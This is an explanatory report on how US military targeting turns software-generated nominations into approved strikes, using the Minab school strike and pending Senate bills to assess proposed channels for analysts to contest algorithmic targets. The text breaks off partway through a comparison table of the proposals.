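# Proposed protected channels for analysts to contest algorithmic target nominations

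## How does software's suggestion become an approved target, and where could an analyst object?

A protected channel for contesting algorithmic target nominations would give intelligence analysts a formal way to object to a target that software has proposed, before anyone attacks it. A target nomination is a proposal to approve a particular person, object or place for attack. It is algorithmic when software produces or ranks it and people then review it. The software is a decision-support system, which means it informs or recommends military decisions but does not release weapons.

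Analysts are the intelligence and targeting specialists who examine the evidence behind a nomination. They do not approve strikes; the approving chain does, meaning the officers through whom a nomination passes on its way to the commander who authorises the attack. An analyst can therefore have good reason to think a nomination is wrong but have no say over what happens to it.

### One nomination, step by step

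The American procedure is convenient to follow because so much of it is in writing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the general doctrine, and their *Target Development Standards* (2016) gives the detailed rules for building and checking a target. Individual commands may tailor some of the steps.

Suppose that software analysing drone video marks a walled compound as a store for rocket launchers. The joint force commander, who commands all the services' forces in the operation, has already issued guidance on which kinds of target matter most, what counts as identification, and who may validate targets on the commander's behalf. A staff member submits the compound for development. An analyst then opens an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages containing imagery, intelligence, and planning and legal notes. The analyst has to work out what the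 compound is, what it does for the enemy, and how it fits into the larger system of launchers, crews and supply roads. This analyst is probably closer to the raw evidence than anyone else in the process. Planners further along get a brief that summarises the folder.

Reviewers at the command then check the folder against the development standards, independently of whoever built it. If it falls short, they send it back with detailed feedback. Popular Science quoted one standard in *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*: a folder without at least minimal notes on collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and their property) is incomplete and should not go on to vetting. A compound whose folder passes becomes a "candidate target".

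Vetting checks only whether the intelligence is accurate. The command asks the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which handles imagery) and the National Security Agency (which handles intercepted communications) whether the folder describes the compound correctly. They review nine elements, including the compound's identity, location and function, and the sourcing. Each agency votes to concur, concur with comments, nonconcur or abstain. An agency that votes nonconcur must give its reasons, and the votes go into the target database. The agencies normally have ten working days for a batch of about twenty targets, or 48 hours when the command can justify the urgency. If an agency's analyst agrees that the compound holds launchers but worries about the families next door, that concern is left for the next step.

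Vetting is also optional. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that a commander who skipped it might run significantly more operational risk. In 2018 they reserved vetting for targets that the commander thinks people could easily mischaracterise, or that might have both military and civilian uses, because vetting everything would overwhelm the agencies. An agency's nonconcur is advice, since the agencies' responses "do not restrict a commander's authority to engage a target".

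Legal review begins at validation, when a senior officer, typically the command's head of operations, considers a legal adviser's recommendation and checks the compound against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force). Until then, the compound is not formally a target. If it passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are limits on how or when anyone may attack it. Each restriction carries a note of who imposed it, why, for how long, and who may lift it. If the compound turns out to be a clinic, it comes off the lists and may go on the no-strike list of protected places.

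Planners can choose a target once it is listed, but it may never be attacked. The air, land, sea and other components of the force nominate targets from the lists for a set period, such as the next round of air tasking, and staff merge their choices into one ranked list. The commander approves, rejects or changes that list. Meanwhile, specialists match weapons to the compound and estimate the collateral damage. If they expect the damage to exceed a set threshold, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The commander should also consider any concerns the intelligence agencies have, and the agencies should have another chance to raise them at the board that coordinates targeting, especially if the validation is no longer recent.

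A unit then plans the mission, confirms that the earlier decisions still hold, and strikes. Afterwards, analysts assess the physical damage, any collateral damage, how the weapon performed, and whether to attack again.

The compound is a planned target, which the force develops and approves ahead of time (deliberate targeting, in military terms). A fleeting target is one that the force finds during operations and that may soon move or disappear. Attacking one is called dynamic targeting and usually happens within the current 24-hour period. Say the software picks up a truck leaving the compound with a launcher on the back. Operators find it, establish its position and identity, track it, decide whether and how to attack, carry out any attack, and assess the result. The legal checks still apply, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that such a target may get a less detailed description, so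 long as the intelligence meets the operational and legal requirements. An armed aircraft that detects the target itself can carry out the whole sequence, with a much shorter approval.

Vetting seems hard to fit into dynamic targeting. Most of these decisions are made within 24 hours, and even the 48-hour version of vetting takes twice that long, though commands can ask for something faster. The services' detailed manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution, so outsiders cannot check what part an analyst's dissent plays in it.

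### What the software does

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists six functions of a military decision-support system. The system takes in and connects many kinds of data, generates suggestions fitted to each user's job, and lets users build their own displays. It also automates some of the steps that carry out a decision, shares one body of knowledge among many users, and passes information directly to other military systems so that nobody has to retype it.

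Their main example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. *Maven's dawn*, by the journalist Namir Shabibi (2026), describes two novel parts of the programme: computer-vision models trained on drone and satellite imagery to pick out objects such as vehicles, and a single screen that brings together feeds from drones, radar, satellites and text.

For the compound, a detection in the video might start the nomination, linked records might fill much of the folder, and a ranking might move the nomination up an officer's queue. The system might then suggest a unit to strike the compound and draft the order. Some of this is inference from the six functions, because Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco do not describe Maven's workflow screen by screen.

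The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, without great success, but by 2022 had made it central to its targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people there could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The system had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every combatant command (the top-level US military headquarters, most of them regional) had licences by early 2026. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI tools cut work from hours or days to seconds.

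Using a staff of 20 instead of 2,000 also means that fewer people read the nominations. Not all of the 2,000 were checking evidence, and some of their work was surely drudgery, but with a staff of 20, a nomination is less likely to be seen by someone who happens to know the neighbourhood.

### What an analyst might catch

The most basic error is misidentification. For example, a compound thought to hold launchers may actually store farm machinery, and the long tubes in the video may be irrigation pipe. A description that was once correct may also be out of date, because the launchers left in the spring and a family has moved in. Under the targeting rules, each command limits how old the intelligence behind a listed target may be, and a target that passes the limit comes off the list until it is vetted and validated again. This safeguard does not catch outdated information that someone has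 copied under a new date.

An analyst might also notice civilians the damage estimate left out, such as people who queue each morning at a bakery across the road. Or the model's inference may be weak, for example if the only evidence for targeting the compound is a phone that now belongs to someone else.

Such mistakes predate Maven. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2015 American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Software presents an answer that already looks finished, which adds the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

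A case from Syria suggests that a strike can hit the wrong people even when the software's detection is correct. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died. A survivor, Barakat, told NPR that the three of them were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was in treating it as a threat. An analyst with a few minutes and someone to tell might have questioned that judgement.

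### The Somalia figures

It is hard to establish whether software makes such errors more common, as the latest attempt shows. In November 2026, Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm from military strikes, and the news site The Intercept jointly published Shabibi's analysis of alleged American strikes in Somalia. It compares the two years before Maven's models arrived there, in December 2017, with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) relays the results. Airwars counted 64 strikes in the first period and 153 in the second. Its minimum count of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, and the share of strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five.

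Much of the increase follows from the number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Some change in the strikes themselves would have to account for the other 19 or so deaths, and Maven is only one possible cause. Shortly before it arrived, the Trump administration had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

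The counts are themselves uncertain. Airwars builds them from military statements, news reports, photographs, videos and social media, according to The Intercept (2020). Airwars' archived summary page, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths for the campaign since 2007, counting only incidents that US forces confirmed or for which Airwars graded the reporting as fair. The two periods in the November analysis total 104, presumably because that analysis includes weaker reports or uses later revisions. US forces had confirmed five deaths.

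The biggest obstacle to judging the software's effect on harm is that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. One exception came in 2024, when Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven had helped to identify targets for strikes in Iraq. Airwars calls this the first such public statement about individual strikes. Nobody outside the military can tell which strikes in Somalia were AI-assisted. Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence that the software reduced harm, but the figures cannot show that it increased harm either, because too many other causes are involved. Manson's book *Project Maven*, a source for the analysis, gives a reason for suspicion. It reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent, although Bot Mutiny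 notes that these figures may not apply to Somalia. A record of which nominations came from software, and which of those an analyst disputed, would at least give investigators a starting point.

### Where an objection could enter today

An analyst who doubts that the compound is a valid target has several chances to object. The formal ones in the table come from the Joint Chiefs' rules. The informal ones (a word with a supervisor, a call to the operations floor) are inferences about how any staff works.

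| Step | How a doubt could enter | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Building the folder | The analyst tells a supervisor or notes the doubt in the folder | The supervisor decides whether to pursue it |
| Review of the folder | A reviewer finds it below standard | The folder goes back with written reasons |
| Vetting | An agency votes nonconcur and gives reasons | The vote goes on record; the commander may still attack |
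| Validation | An analyst speaks to the legal adviser or the operations staff | The validating officer decides |
| Approval of the ranked list | An intelligence agency repeats its concern at the board | The commander should consider it, then decides |
| The strike | An analyst watching the video calls the operations floor | The officer running the strike decides |
| Damage assessment | An analyst reports that the target was wrong | Too late for this strike, though it may prevent another |

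The folder review can stop a nomination, but it tests whether the folder meets the standards, and a well-documented folder can still be wrong. Vetting comes closest to a real channel for dissent, because the dissent is written, includes reasons and comes from outside the command. But the dissent is an agency's, and an analyst on the commander's own staff has no vote. An agency can also ask for a restriction on the target, and the validating officer decides whether to grant it.

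An analyst with an informal doubt has much less to rely on. Nobody has to answer the doubt, and the nomination keeps moving in the meantime. The doubt goes to the people who want the target approved, or to someone who works for them. Many commanders will listen anyway, but whether they do depends on the individual and on how much time they have, which is little when a force strikes a thousand or more targets in a day.

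Designs for a protected channel draw on four elements, singly or together:

- A logged objection with a duty to answer is an analyst's recorded statement, attached to the nomination, that it is wrong or insufficiently supported, to which a named person must respond in writing.
- An automatic hold is a rule or software lock that stops a disputed nomination from moving forward until someone with authority lifts it, separate from the duty under the law of war to suspend certain attacks.
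- An outside reviewer is a person or office that can decide the dispute and does not report to the officers who want the target approved.
- Protection from reprisal shields the analyst from penalties for objecting, such as a poor evaluation, reassignment, loss of clearance or dismissal.

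## What happened to the warnings before the Minab school strike?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A preliminary American military inquiry found that the United States had struck the school by mistake.

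The US military already had information that could have prevented the mistake. An analyst had reportedly noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but the note never reached the people choosing targets. Commanders also reportedly went ahead despite warnings in US target databases that the intelligence on Iran was old and needed checking.

In this case, a note was lost and a warning was overridden. No public account describes an analyst disagreeing with an algorithm, or with an officer who trusted one. The case is still a fair test for a protected channel, because the doubts were correct and a channel that could not have carried them would be of little use. Most public information about the case comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, since the Pentagon had not released its investigation by late September 2026.

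### A school with a military label

The school was on the same block as a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once belonged to that base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence went up between the two some time between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building came down, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), citing CNN, describes an image from December 2025 of people apparently playing in the yard.

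Information about the school was public. The school had a website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that the US Defense Intelligence Agency's "target coding" still labelled the school building as a military target when the agency sent the data to US Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Officers there used the outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. If that account is right, the missiles probably hit the location the officers intended.

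How the label survived is less clear. A newsletter, *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, plausibly guesses that the military had given the entire compound one number in its Basic Encyclopedia, a catalogue of sites worldwide. If so, the school would have kept the label when the fence went up, and the record would have become wrong without anyone making a new mistake.

### Why the 2019 note could not reach the approver

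Bloomberg reported the note's existence in June 2026, in a story the Los Angeles Times also carried. According to that report, as relayed in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops its targets. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to it.

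The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s, and people still enter much of its content by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both MIDB and its intended replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which is supposed to automate much of that work. The move to MARS is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. Old data had also been a problem before Minab. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data was 10 or 20 years old.

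Nobody has published the full path of the Minab record, but the targeting procedure suggests how the note would have been lost. The analyst would write the remark in one tool without changing the MIDB entry. Years later, someone preparing targets would pull up that entry and find the site listed as military. The approving officer would then see a summary of a record that never contained the doubt. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from before the note became public, notes that a legal review based on the old classification would not have exposed the error.

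People apparently had other chances to correct the record. In July 2026, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the Pentagon about press reports that reviewers had looked at the site several more times after 2019 without anyone updating the database. The public does not know what those reviewers examined. They may have checked the base but not the building beside it, or written remarks in tools with the same defect. One of CNN's sources also mentioned a separate surveillance tool that had detected the changes, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). This could be another description of the 2019 note, or a second detection that also did not lead to a correction.

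Senator Tim Kaine wrote separately to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, on 24 July. Kaine (2026) expected the Pentagon's report to explain why officials "ignored" the analyst's concerns. "Ignored" is probably the wrong word for what happened to the note, since ignoring a concern normally requires having seen it. Kaine's numbered questions were more to the point, and began by asking what formal procedures exist for analysts to report concerns about potential targets and for reviewing a target once someone has raised a concern. He asked for answers by 14 August.

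### The warnings that did arrive

Warnings that the intelligence was old got much further. On 7 July, CNN (2026) reported, citing three sources familiar with the decisions, that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases and approved strikes on out-of-date targets, including the school. According to Yuan's account of the report, both MIDB and MARS carried clear notices that users had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it. Common Dreams, relaying the same report, describes messages to senior officials that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason for going ahead.

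CNN's sources also attributed the hurry to Pentagon leaders, who pressed officers below them to supply targets quickly in the last phase before the war and for weeks after it began. Central Command's staff and the intelligence analysts could not update every target record, so they started with what seemed most dangerous to American forces, such as mobile missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority records, including the one for the Minab site, were still out of date when the strikes began, some of them by ten years.

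That was a defensible way to ration scarce time. The commanders' later decision to approve unchecked targets is harder to defend. A naval base would not have moved while analysts checked it, and the senators also pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

Other checks should have caught the problem. When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, The New York Times reported. Albergotti's sources described a human review of targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who noticed an anomaly would normally request computer-vision analysis, in which software compares satellite images for changes. It is unclear whether anyone requested it here, or whether Central Command used the optional vetting by outside agencies. A former senior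 intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign.

There may have been too few people to do the checking properly. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the same newspaper that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. Iran's navy had also ranked low among the Defense Intelligence Agency's concerns, below Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. Shanahan still said there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence.

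According to CNN's sources, the warnings concerned the age of the data, and they seem to have covered a large share of the Iranian records. An officer who sees the same notice on target after target learns that all of them carry some risk, but not which one has children in it. The 2019 note recorded that an analyst thought this building was now a school. If the officer had seen the note beside the warning, the target would surely have been harder to approve without further checks.

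The difference between a general and a specific warning may also matter legally. According to Just Security, the international rule on command responsibility would be hard to apply unless commanders had received a specific warning about the misclassification. On the public evidence, they received only a general one.

### The strike and the death counts

Staff had just closed the school because of the war, and many parents had half an hour or less to collect their children. A surviving teacher cited by Airwars (2026) said the first missile struck at about 11:16 a.m. and the second less than a minute later. After the first explosion, the principal and a teacher moved pupils into a prayer room, and the second missile hit that part of the building. Some accounts, including Just Security's, report three missiles.

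The death tolls differ, partly because the early ones came before all the remains could be identified. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said about 40 per cent of the bodies were at first unidentifiable. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. In April the Minab prosecutor revised an earlier total of 168 down to 156: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month fetus. The senators' letter cited press figures of about 120 children killed and at least 175 deaths in total. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Its count is probably the most reliable of these because it lists each person by name and draws on sources outside the government.

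### An investigation without a published report

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. By 11 March, people briefed on the preliminary findings were describing the outdated data to The New York Times. In May, Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the inquiry was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). He also said that month that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*).

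The investigating officer, a general from outside Central Command, submitted findings in April, but Central Command did not make them public. CNN's Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the military had also not done a normal step in damage assessment. Analysts completed the first two stages within a week of the strike, but as of early July nobody had ordered the third, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official said that the independent investigation replaced that stage and that the delay came from failures going back years. Cohen's sources disagreed, saying that both reviews could have run at once. They also said that Central Command had restricted the interview material to a handful of officers while others were still choosing targets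 in Iran.

In September, Bloomberg published the most detailed account of the findings so far, based on information from officials involved in the inquiry. *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, used the Bloomberg account's best-known phrase in its headline. The officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon said only that the incident remained under investigation.

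### Did AI play a part?

Investigators examined whether AI models or data-processing programs had caused the error, and officials told The New York Times early on that new technology was an unlikely cause. Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that the people who build target lists years before a war were to blame. They said the compound was a planned target, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving ones. Albergotti argued that AI would be unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have exposed it.

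Bloomberg's September account complicates this but does not overturn it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter post, relays the findings, but its headline overstates them. The post lists overreliance on AI as one of several failures, alongside the outdated intelligence and cuts to civilian-protection staff. Maven had sped up the work on target lists, and with more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours, staff had little time for each one. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the intelligence on Minab.

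Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. The addition suggests that the software had not been making these checks before, although some users thought it was, but it is not an admission of fault.

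These accounts are reasonably consistent. People created the wrong label long before Maven could have been involved. The software then helped the staff move faster, and some of them seem to have assumed the record was accurate because Maven raised no warning. That would be a form of automation bias, though there is little published evidence for it. It is also slightly hard to reconcile with CNN's report of warnings in the databases. Perhaps the staff who relied on Maven never saw the notices that their commanders had read, or the two groups of sources are protecting different people.

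It also remains unknown whether Maven suggested or ranked the Minab target. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the system to identify top-priority targets. If Minab was among them, the algorithm nominated a target because of a human error. Just Security had raised this concern in March, warning that a system that takes in old target codes without checking them can make an outdated label look like new analysis.

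### The four elements against the facts

Logging objections and requiring a written answer would probably have mattered most, because there was no hurry in 2019. Someone would have had to respond to the claim that the building was a school, and would have had almost seven years to look at a photograph. Even a poor answer, such as a promise to check later, would have left the doubt on record for the planners in 2026 to find.

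Whether a protected channel would have caught the analyst's 2019 note depends on where the channel records objections. There may have been no nomination to object to at the time, only an old entry in a database. The analyst may not have known the entry existed, or thought of the note as an objection. A channel that opens only when somebody proposes a strike would therefore have missed the note, and so would one built into another unconnected tool. To catch it, the channel would have to accept doubts about any site in the target database, and the software would have to match each doubt to the right record, perhaps by location.

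The duty to answer would have helped less with the warnings of 2026. A commander who bypassed them for expediency could have entered that as the reason on a form, possibly once for the entire list. Requiring a separate signed answer for each target might have slowed this down, but no public source gives the number of targets that carried a warning.

An automatic hold might have failed as the warnings did. The commanders who bypassed the notices could have lifted the hold for the same reason, if they had also had the authority to do so. The Joint Chiefs already had a similar rule, which requires a target to be validated again when its intelligence is too old. Kaine's letter describes the school as repeatedly "revalidated", so the rule may have been followed without anyone taking a fresh look at the building.

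Still, a hold makes most sense for a target like Minab, a fixed base that the planners themselves had ranked as not urgent. Waiting for someone to compare two satellite images would have delayed the strike by perhaps a day. The argument against waiting is that a first strike relies on surprise, and an active missile base can use or disperse its weapons in the meantime. But if only a person outside the command could have lifted the hold, one target at a time, somebody would at least have had to make that argument about Minab in particular.

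An outside reviewer would have had nothing to decide about the 2019 note, because nobody brought a dispute. The 2026 warnings could have gone to a reviewer automatically, but whether that helped would have depended on what the reviewer checked. The target database would have shown them the same military label everyone else saw, while they would probably have noticed the yard in the December 2025 image. Independence from Central Command would not have been enough, because the wrong label came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which does not answer to that command. NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade followed a similar failure, in which the CIA supplied faulty target data and military planners assumed the agency had verified the site.

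Protection from reprisal has the weakest connection to the known facts. The analyst in 2019 recorded the doubt, and nobody has reported that the analyst suffered for it or that fear kept anyone else quiet. The weeks before the war may have been different. Staff were under pressure to produce targets, and they knew that Hegseth had removed the Defense Intelligence Agency's director after an unwelcome assessment of earlier strikes on Iran. An analyst with doubts about an old naval base could well have decided not to raise them, but no such case has been reported.

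## What has been proposed, and how much of a channel does each proposal contain?

By the summer of 2026, six bills on military AI were before the US Senate, and both chambers of Congress were writing rules on the subject into their versions of the annual defence authorisation bill. None of these texts is known to combine all four elements of a protected channel. Several would improve the records of how people and software choose targets, and one would protect staff who report concerns about AI. But they would mostly let the people who operate or command a system reject its output or switch it off, and they offer very little to an analyst who thinks the commander is wrong to accept that output.

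Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the six bills with the two versions of the defence bill. The two bills most relevant to analysts went to the Senate Armed Services Committee in June. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* sets conditions for using AI in high-risk military work. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, sets rules for weapons with some autonomy.

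### Overriding the software and contesting the commander

In an override, someone with authority over a system declines to follow it. For example, an officer who doubts that the walled compound holds rocket launchers can reject the software's detection, and the nomination goes no further. But if the officer accepts the detection and the analyst who watched the video thinks the supposed launch tubes are irrigation pipe, the analyst needs a way to contest the officer's decision, which an override doesn't provide.

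Most of the proposals provide only for overrides. Gillibrand's bill requires clear procedures for trained operators to override or terminate a system's functions, and gives the people accountable for decisions the "authority and practical ability to pause" the software. Schiff's bill requires procedures for operators to terminate and disable all of a weapon's functions. According to Just Security, section 1647 of the Senate's defence bill requires that commanders and operators be able to supervise, intervene in or end a system's use of force.

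These powers are sensible, since an operator should be able to turn off a system that starts labelling every lorry as a launcher, without asking anyone. But an override only helps if the person who has the doubt can use it. At Minab, the commanders who bypassed the warnings could presumably have taken the school off the list at any time, so a stronger override would not have given them any new power.

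One reason to write bills this way is to keep it clear who is responsible for an attack. The law of war holds commanders responsible, and Schiff's bill would make one designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed. That commander would also have to exercise ultimate discretion over the use of force. If an analyst could block the commander, it would be harder to say who was responsible for a mistaken strike, or for a launcher that escaped during the dispute. This is a serious argument against an automatic hold, and against giving an outside reviewer the power to decide. It is a much weaker argument against logging objections and requiring someone to answer them with a reason, because the commander would still make the decision.

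### What the bills offer an analyst with a doubt

Section 4(c) of Gillibrand's bill comes closest to providing a way to raise doubts. It calls for "procedures for elevating uncertainty, anomalous outputs, or significant incidents for further human review". The bill covers targeting software, because its list of high-risk uses includes AI that combines intelligence or recommends targets for lethal operations.

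However, the procedures are for the "accountable human decision-maker or chain of decision-makers", which most naturally means the approving chain. An officer who felt unsure about the compound could send it up for another look. If only the analyst felt unsure, the section would not require anyone to send it for review. Automation bias makes this likely, since an officer who trusts the software too much will not feel uncertain. The Pentagon could write procedures that include analysts, but the bill does not require it to. The bill also does not specify who conducts the review, how long they have, or whether the nomination waits in the meantime.

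The same bill is far more specific about contractors. A company that supplies the Pentagon with a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) would have 72 hours to report stolen model weights or tampering with training data, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour. The Pentagon would then have a week to notify Congress. These deadlines apply to security failures and model behaviour, so an analyst's report that a school is listed as a naval base would probably not trigger them.

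Section 4(c) would need little redrafting to create a logged objection with a duty to answer. It would have to include analysts among the people who can elevate a doubt, attach the doubt to the nomination, and require a named official to answer in writing before approval. Fleeting targets might need a shorter form of answer. None of the six bills appears to contain such wording.

Schiff's bill mentions challenging the software only in a clause about testing. Tests "may include" checking whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject or challenge the system's recommendations. The Pentagon could leave this out and still comply. The idea is still good because a test could show whether people can disagree in practice. For example, testers could plant errors in a batch of nominations and count how many the staff catch at ten nominations an hour, and then at a hundred.

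The Senate's defence bill would also require training for personnel on their ability to question, override or disengage from military AI outputs. This provision might reach more analysts than any other, and it could reduce automation bias if the training is good. But it would not oblige anyone to listen to the analyst afterwards. Just Security also finds that the proposals give little detail on what effective training should include or how it should deal with overreliance.

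The value of an analyst's doubt depends partly on how often analysts are right when the software is wrong. Just Security reports that in early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In snow, its accuracy fell to 30 per cent. Those results are old, and current models are presumably much better. If software now recognises tanks more reliably than people do, more of the objections to its detections will be mistaken, and each will still take time to answer. Analysts could still notice things that a detection score does not measure, such as a building that has changed hands.

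Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act relies on error rates instead. It bans autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement, but allows the defence secretary to waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances if the system makes no more errors than trained operators would. This is a reasonable test of whether to use a system at all, but it cannot show whether the system is right about a particular compound, which is what an analyst would dispute.

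### Records of decisions

Congress seems more ready to require records than any other part of a channel. Schiff's bill calls for records of target-selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, detailed enough to check afterwards whether a strike complied with the rules. Gillibrand's bill would require logs that can support an investigation. Senator Mark Kelly's Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act would make the Pentagon keep records relating to targeting decisions, according to Just Security.

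Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate committee's defence bill also requires systems to keep records of target-selection data and logic. Its AI provisions largely follow a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, with substantial portions of Kelly's added.

Such records might have settled whether Maven suggested or ranked the Minab target, but a log of operators' actions includes a disagreement only if the software has a place to enter it. A phone call to the operations floor would not appear in the log, nor would a note written in an unconnected tool, like the one the analyst reportedly wrote in 2019.

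The record-keeping requirement in Schiff's bill might also not cover the software that matters most. It applies to weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets", which seems to describe Maven. But a later section exempts systems that are not weapon systems, and another exemption covers systems whose sole purpose and outcome is to identify potential targets. The Pentagon could argue that the requirement does not apply to Maven because Maven does not release weapons. Others could argue that it does apply, because the bill counts cueing and prioritising targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. Gillibrand's bill avoids the problem by naming target recommendation directly.

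Section 1647 of the Senate version of the defence bill would set up a repository for failures of autonomous weapons and military AI, and Liang says it would include unintended behaviour and near misses. Section 1502 of the House version would set up a programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems.

A repository could help a channel by collecting cases that show which kinds of nomination tend to be wrong. If an analyst's objection stopped a strike on a farm store, for example, that might count as a near miss. But the repository would receive the case after the dispute was over. It might also exclude errors like the one at Minab, where the software may have worked as intended on an incorrect record.

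### Stopping a target, or sending it to someone else

None of these texts is known to let an analyst's objection stop a nomination. Schiff's bill has something similar to a hold, but it applies when a weapon cannot meet the bill's requirement to work within a set time, area and group of targets. The weapon must then break off until an operator and the commander have re-evaluated the situation. This would stop a drone that strayed outside its area, but not one heading for the wrong compound if that compound was on the approved list.

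The bill also requires "independent review" before a system uses force against a target that nobody has previously authorised. The reviewer is the designated commander, whom the bill defines as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. This review is independent of the software, but an analyst who disagreed with the commander would have to appeal to that same commander.

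Gillibrand's bill brings in someone from outside the command. Before the Pentagon deploys a high-risk application, a senior official must confirm in writing that it has met requirements such as realistic testing and legal review. That official must rank at least as high as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. But the approval covers the application as a whole, so the software could then produce thousands of nominations without this official seeing any of them.

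The table compares the proposals with the existing vetting procedure, in which intelligence agencies check a target's folder. The entries for Kelly's bill and the two defence bills are based on Just Security and Liang, so "none reported" means that neither source describes such a provision.

| Proposal or rule | Logged objection and duty to answer | Automatic hold | Outside reviewer | Protection from reprisal |
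|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing vetting procedure | Partial: an agency can vote nonconcur with written reasons, which the commander should consider | None | None with power to decide; the agencies advise | None in the procedure |
| Gillibrand's bill | Partial: decision-makers can elevate uncertainty, but nobody has to answer an analyst | None; decision-makers can pause the software | None for individual targets | None in its targeting provisions |
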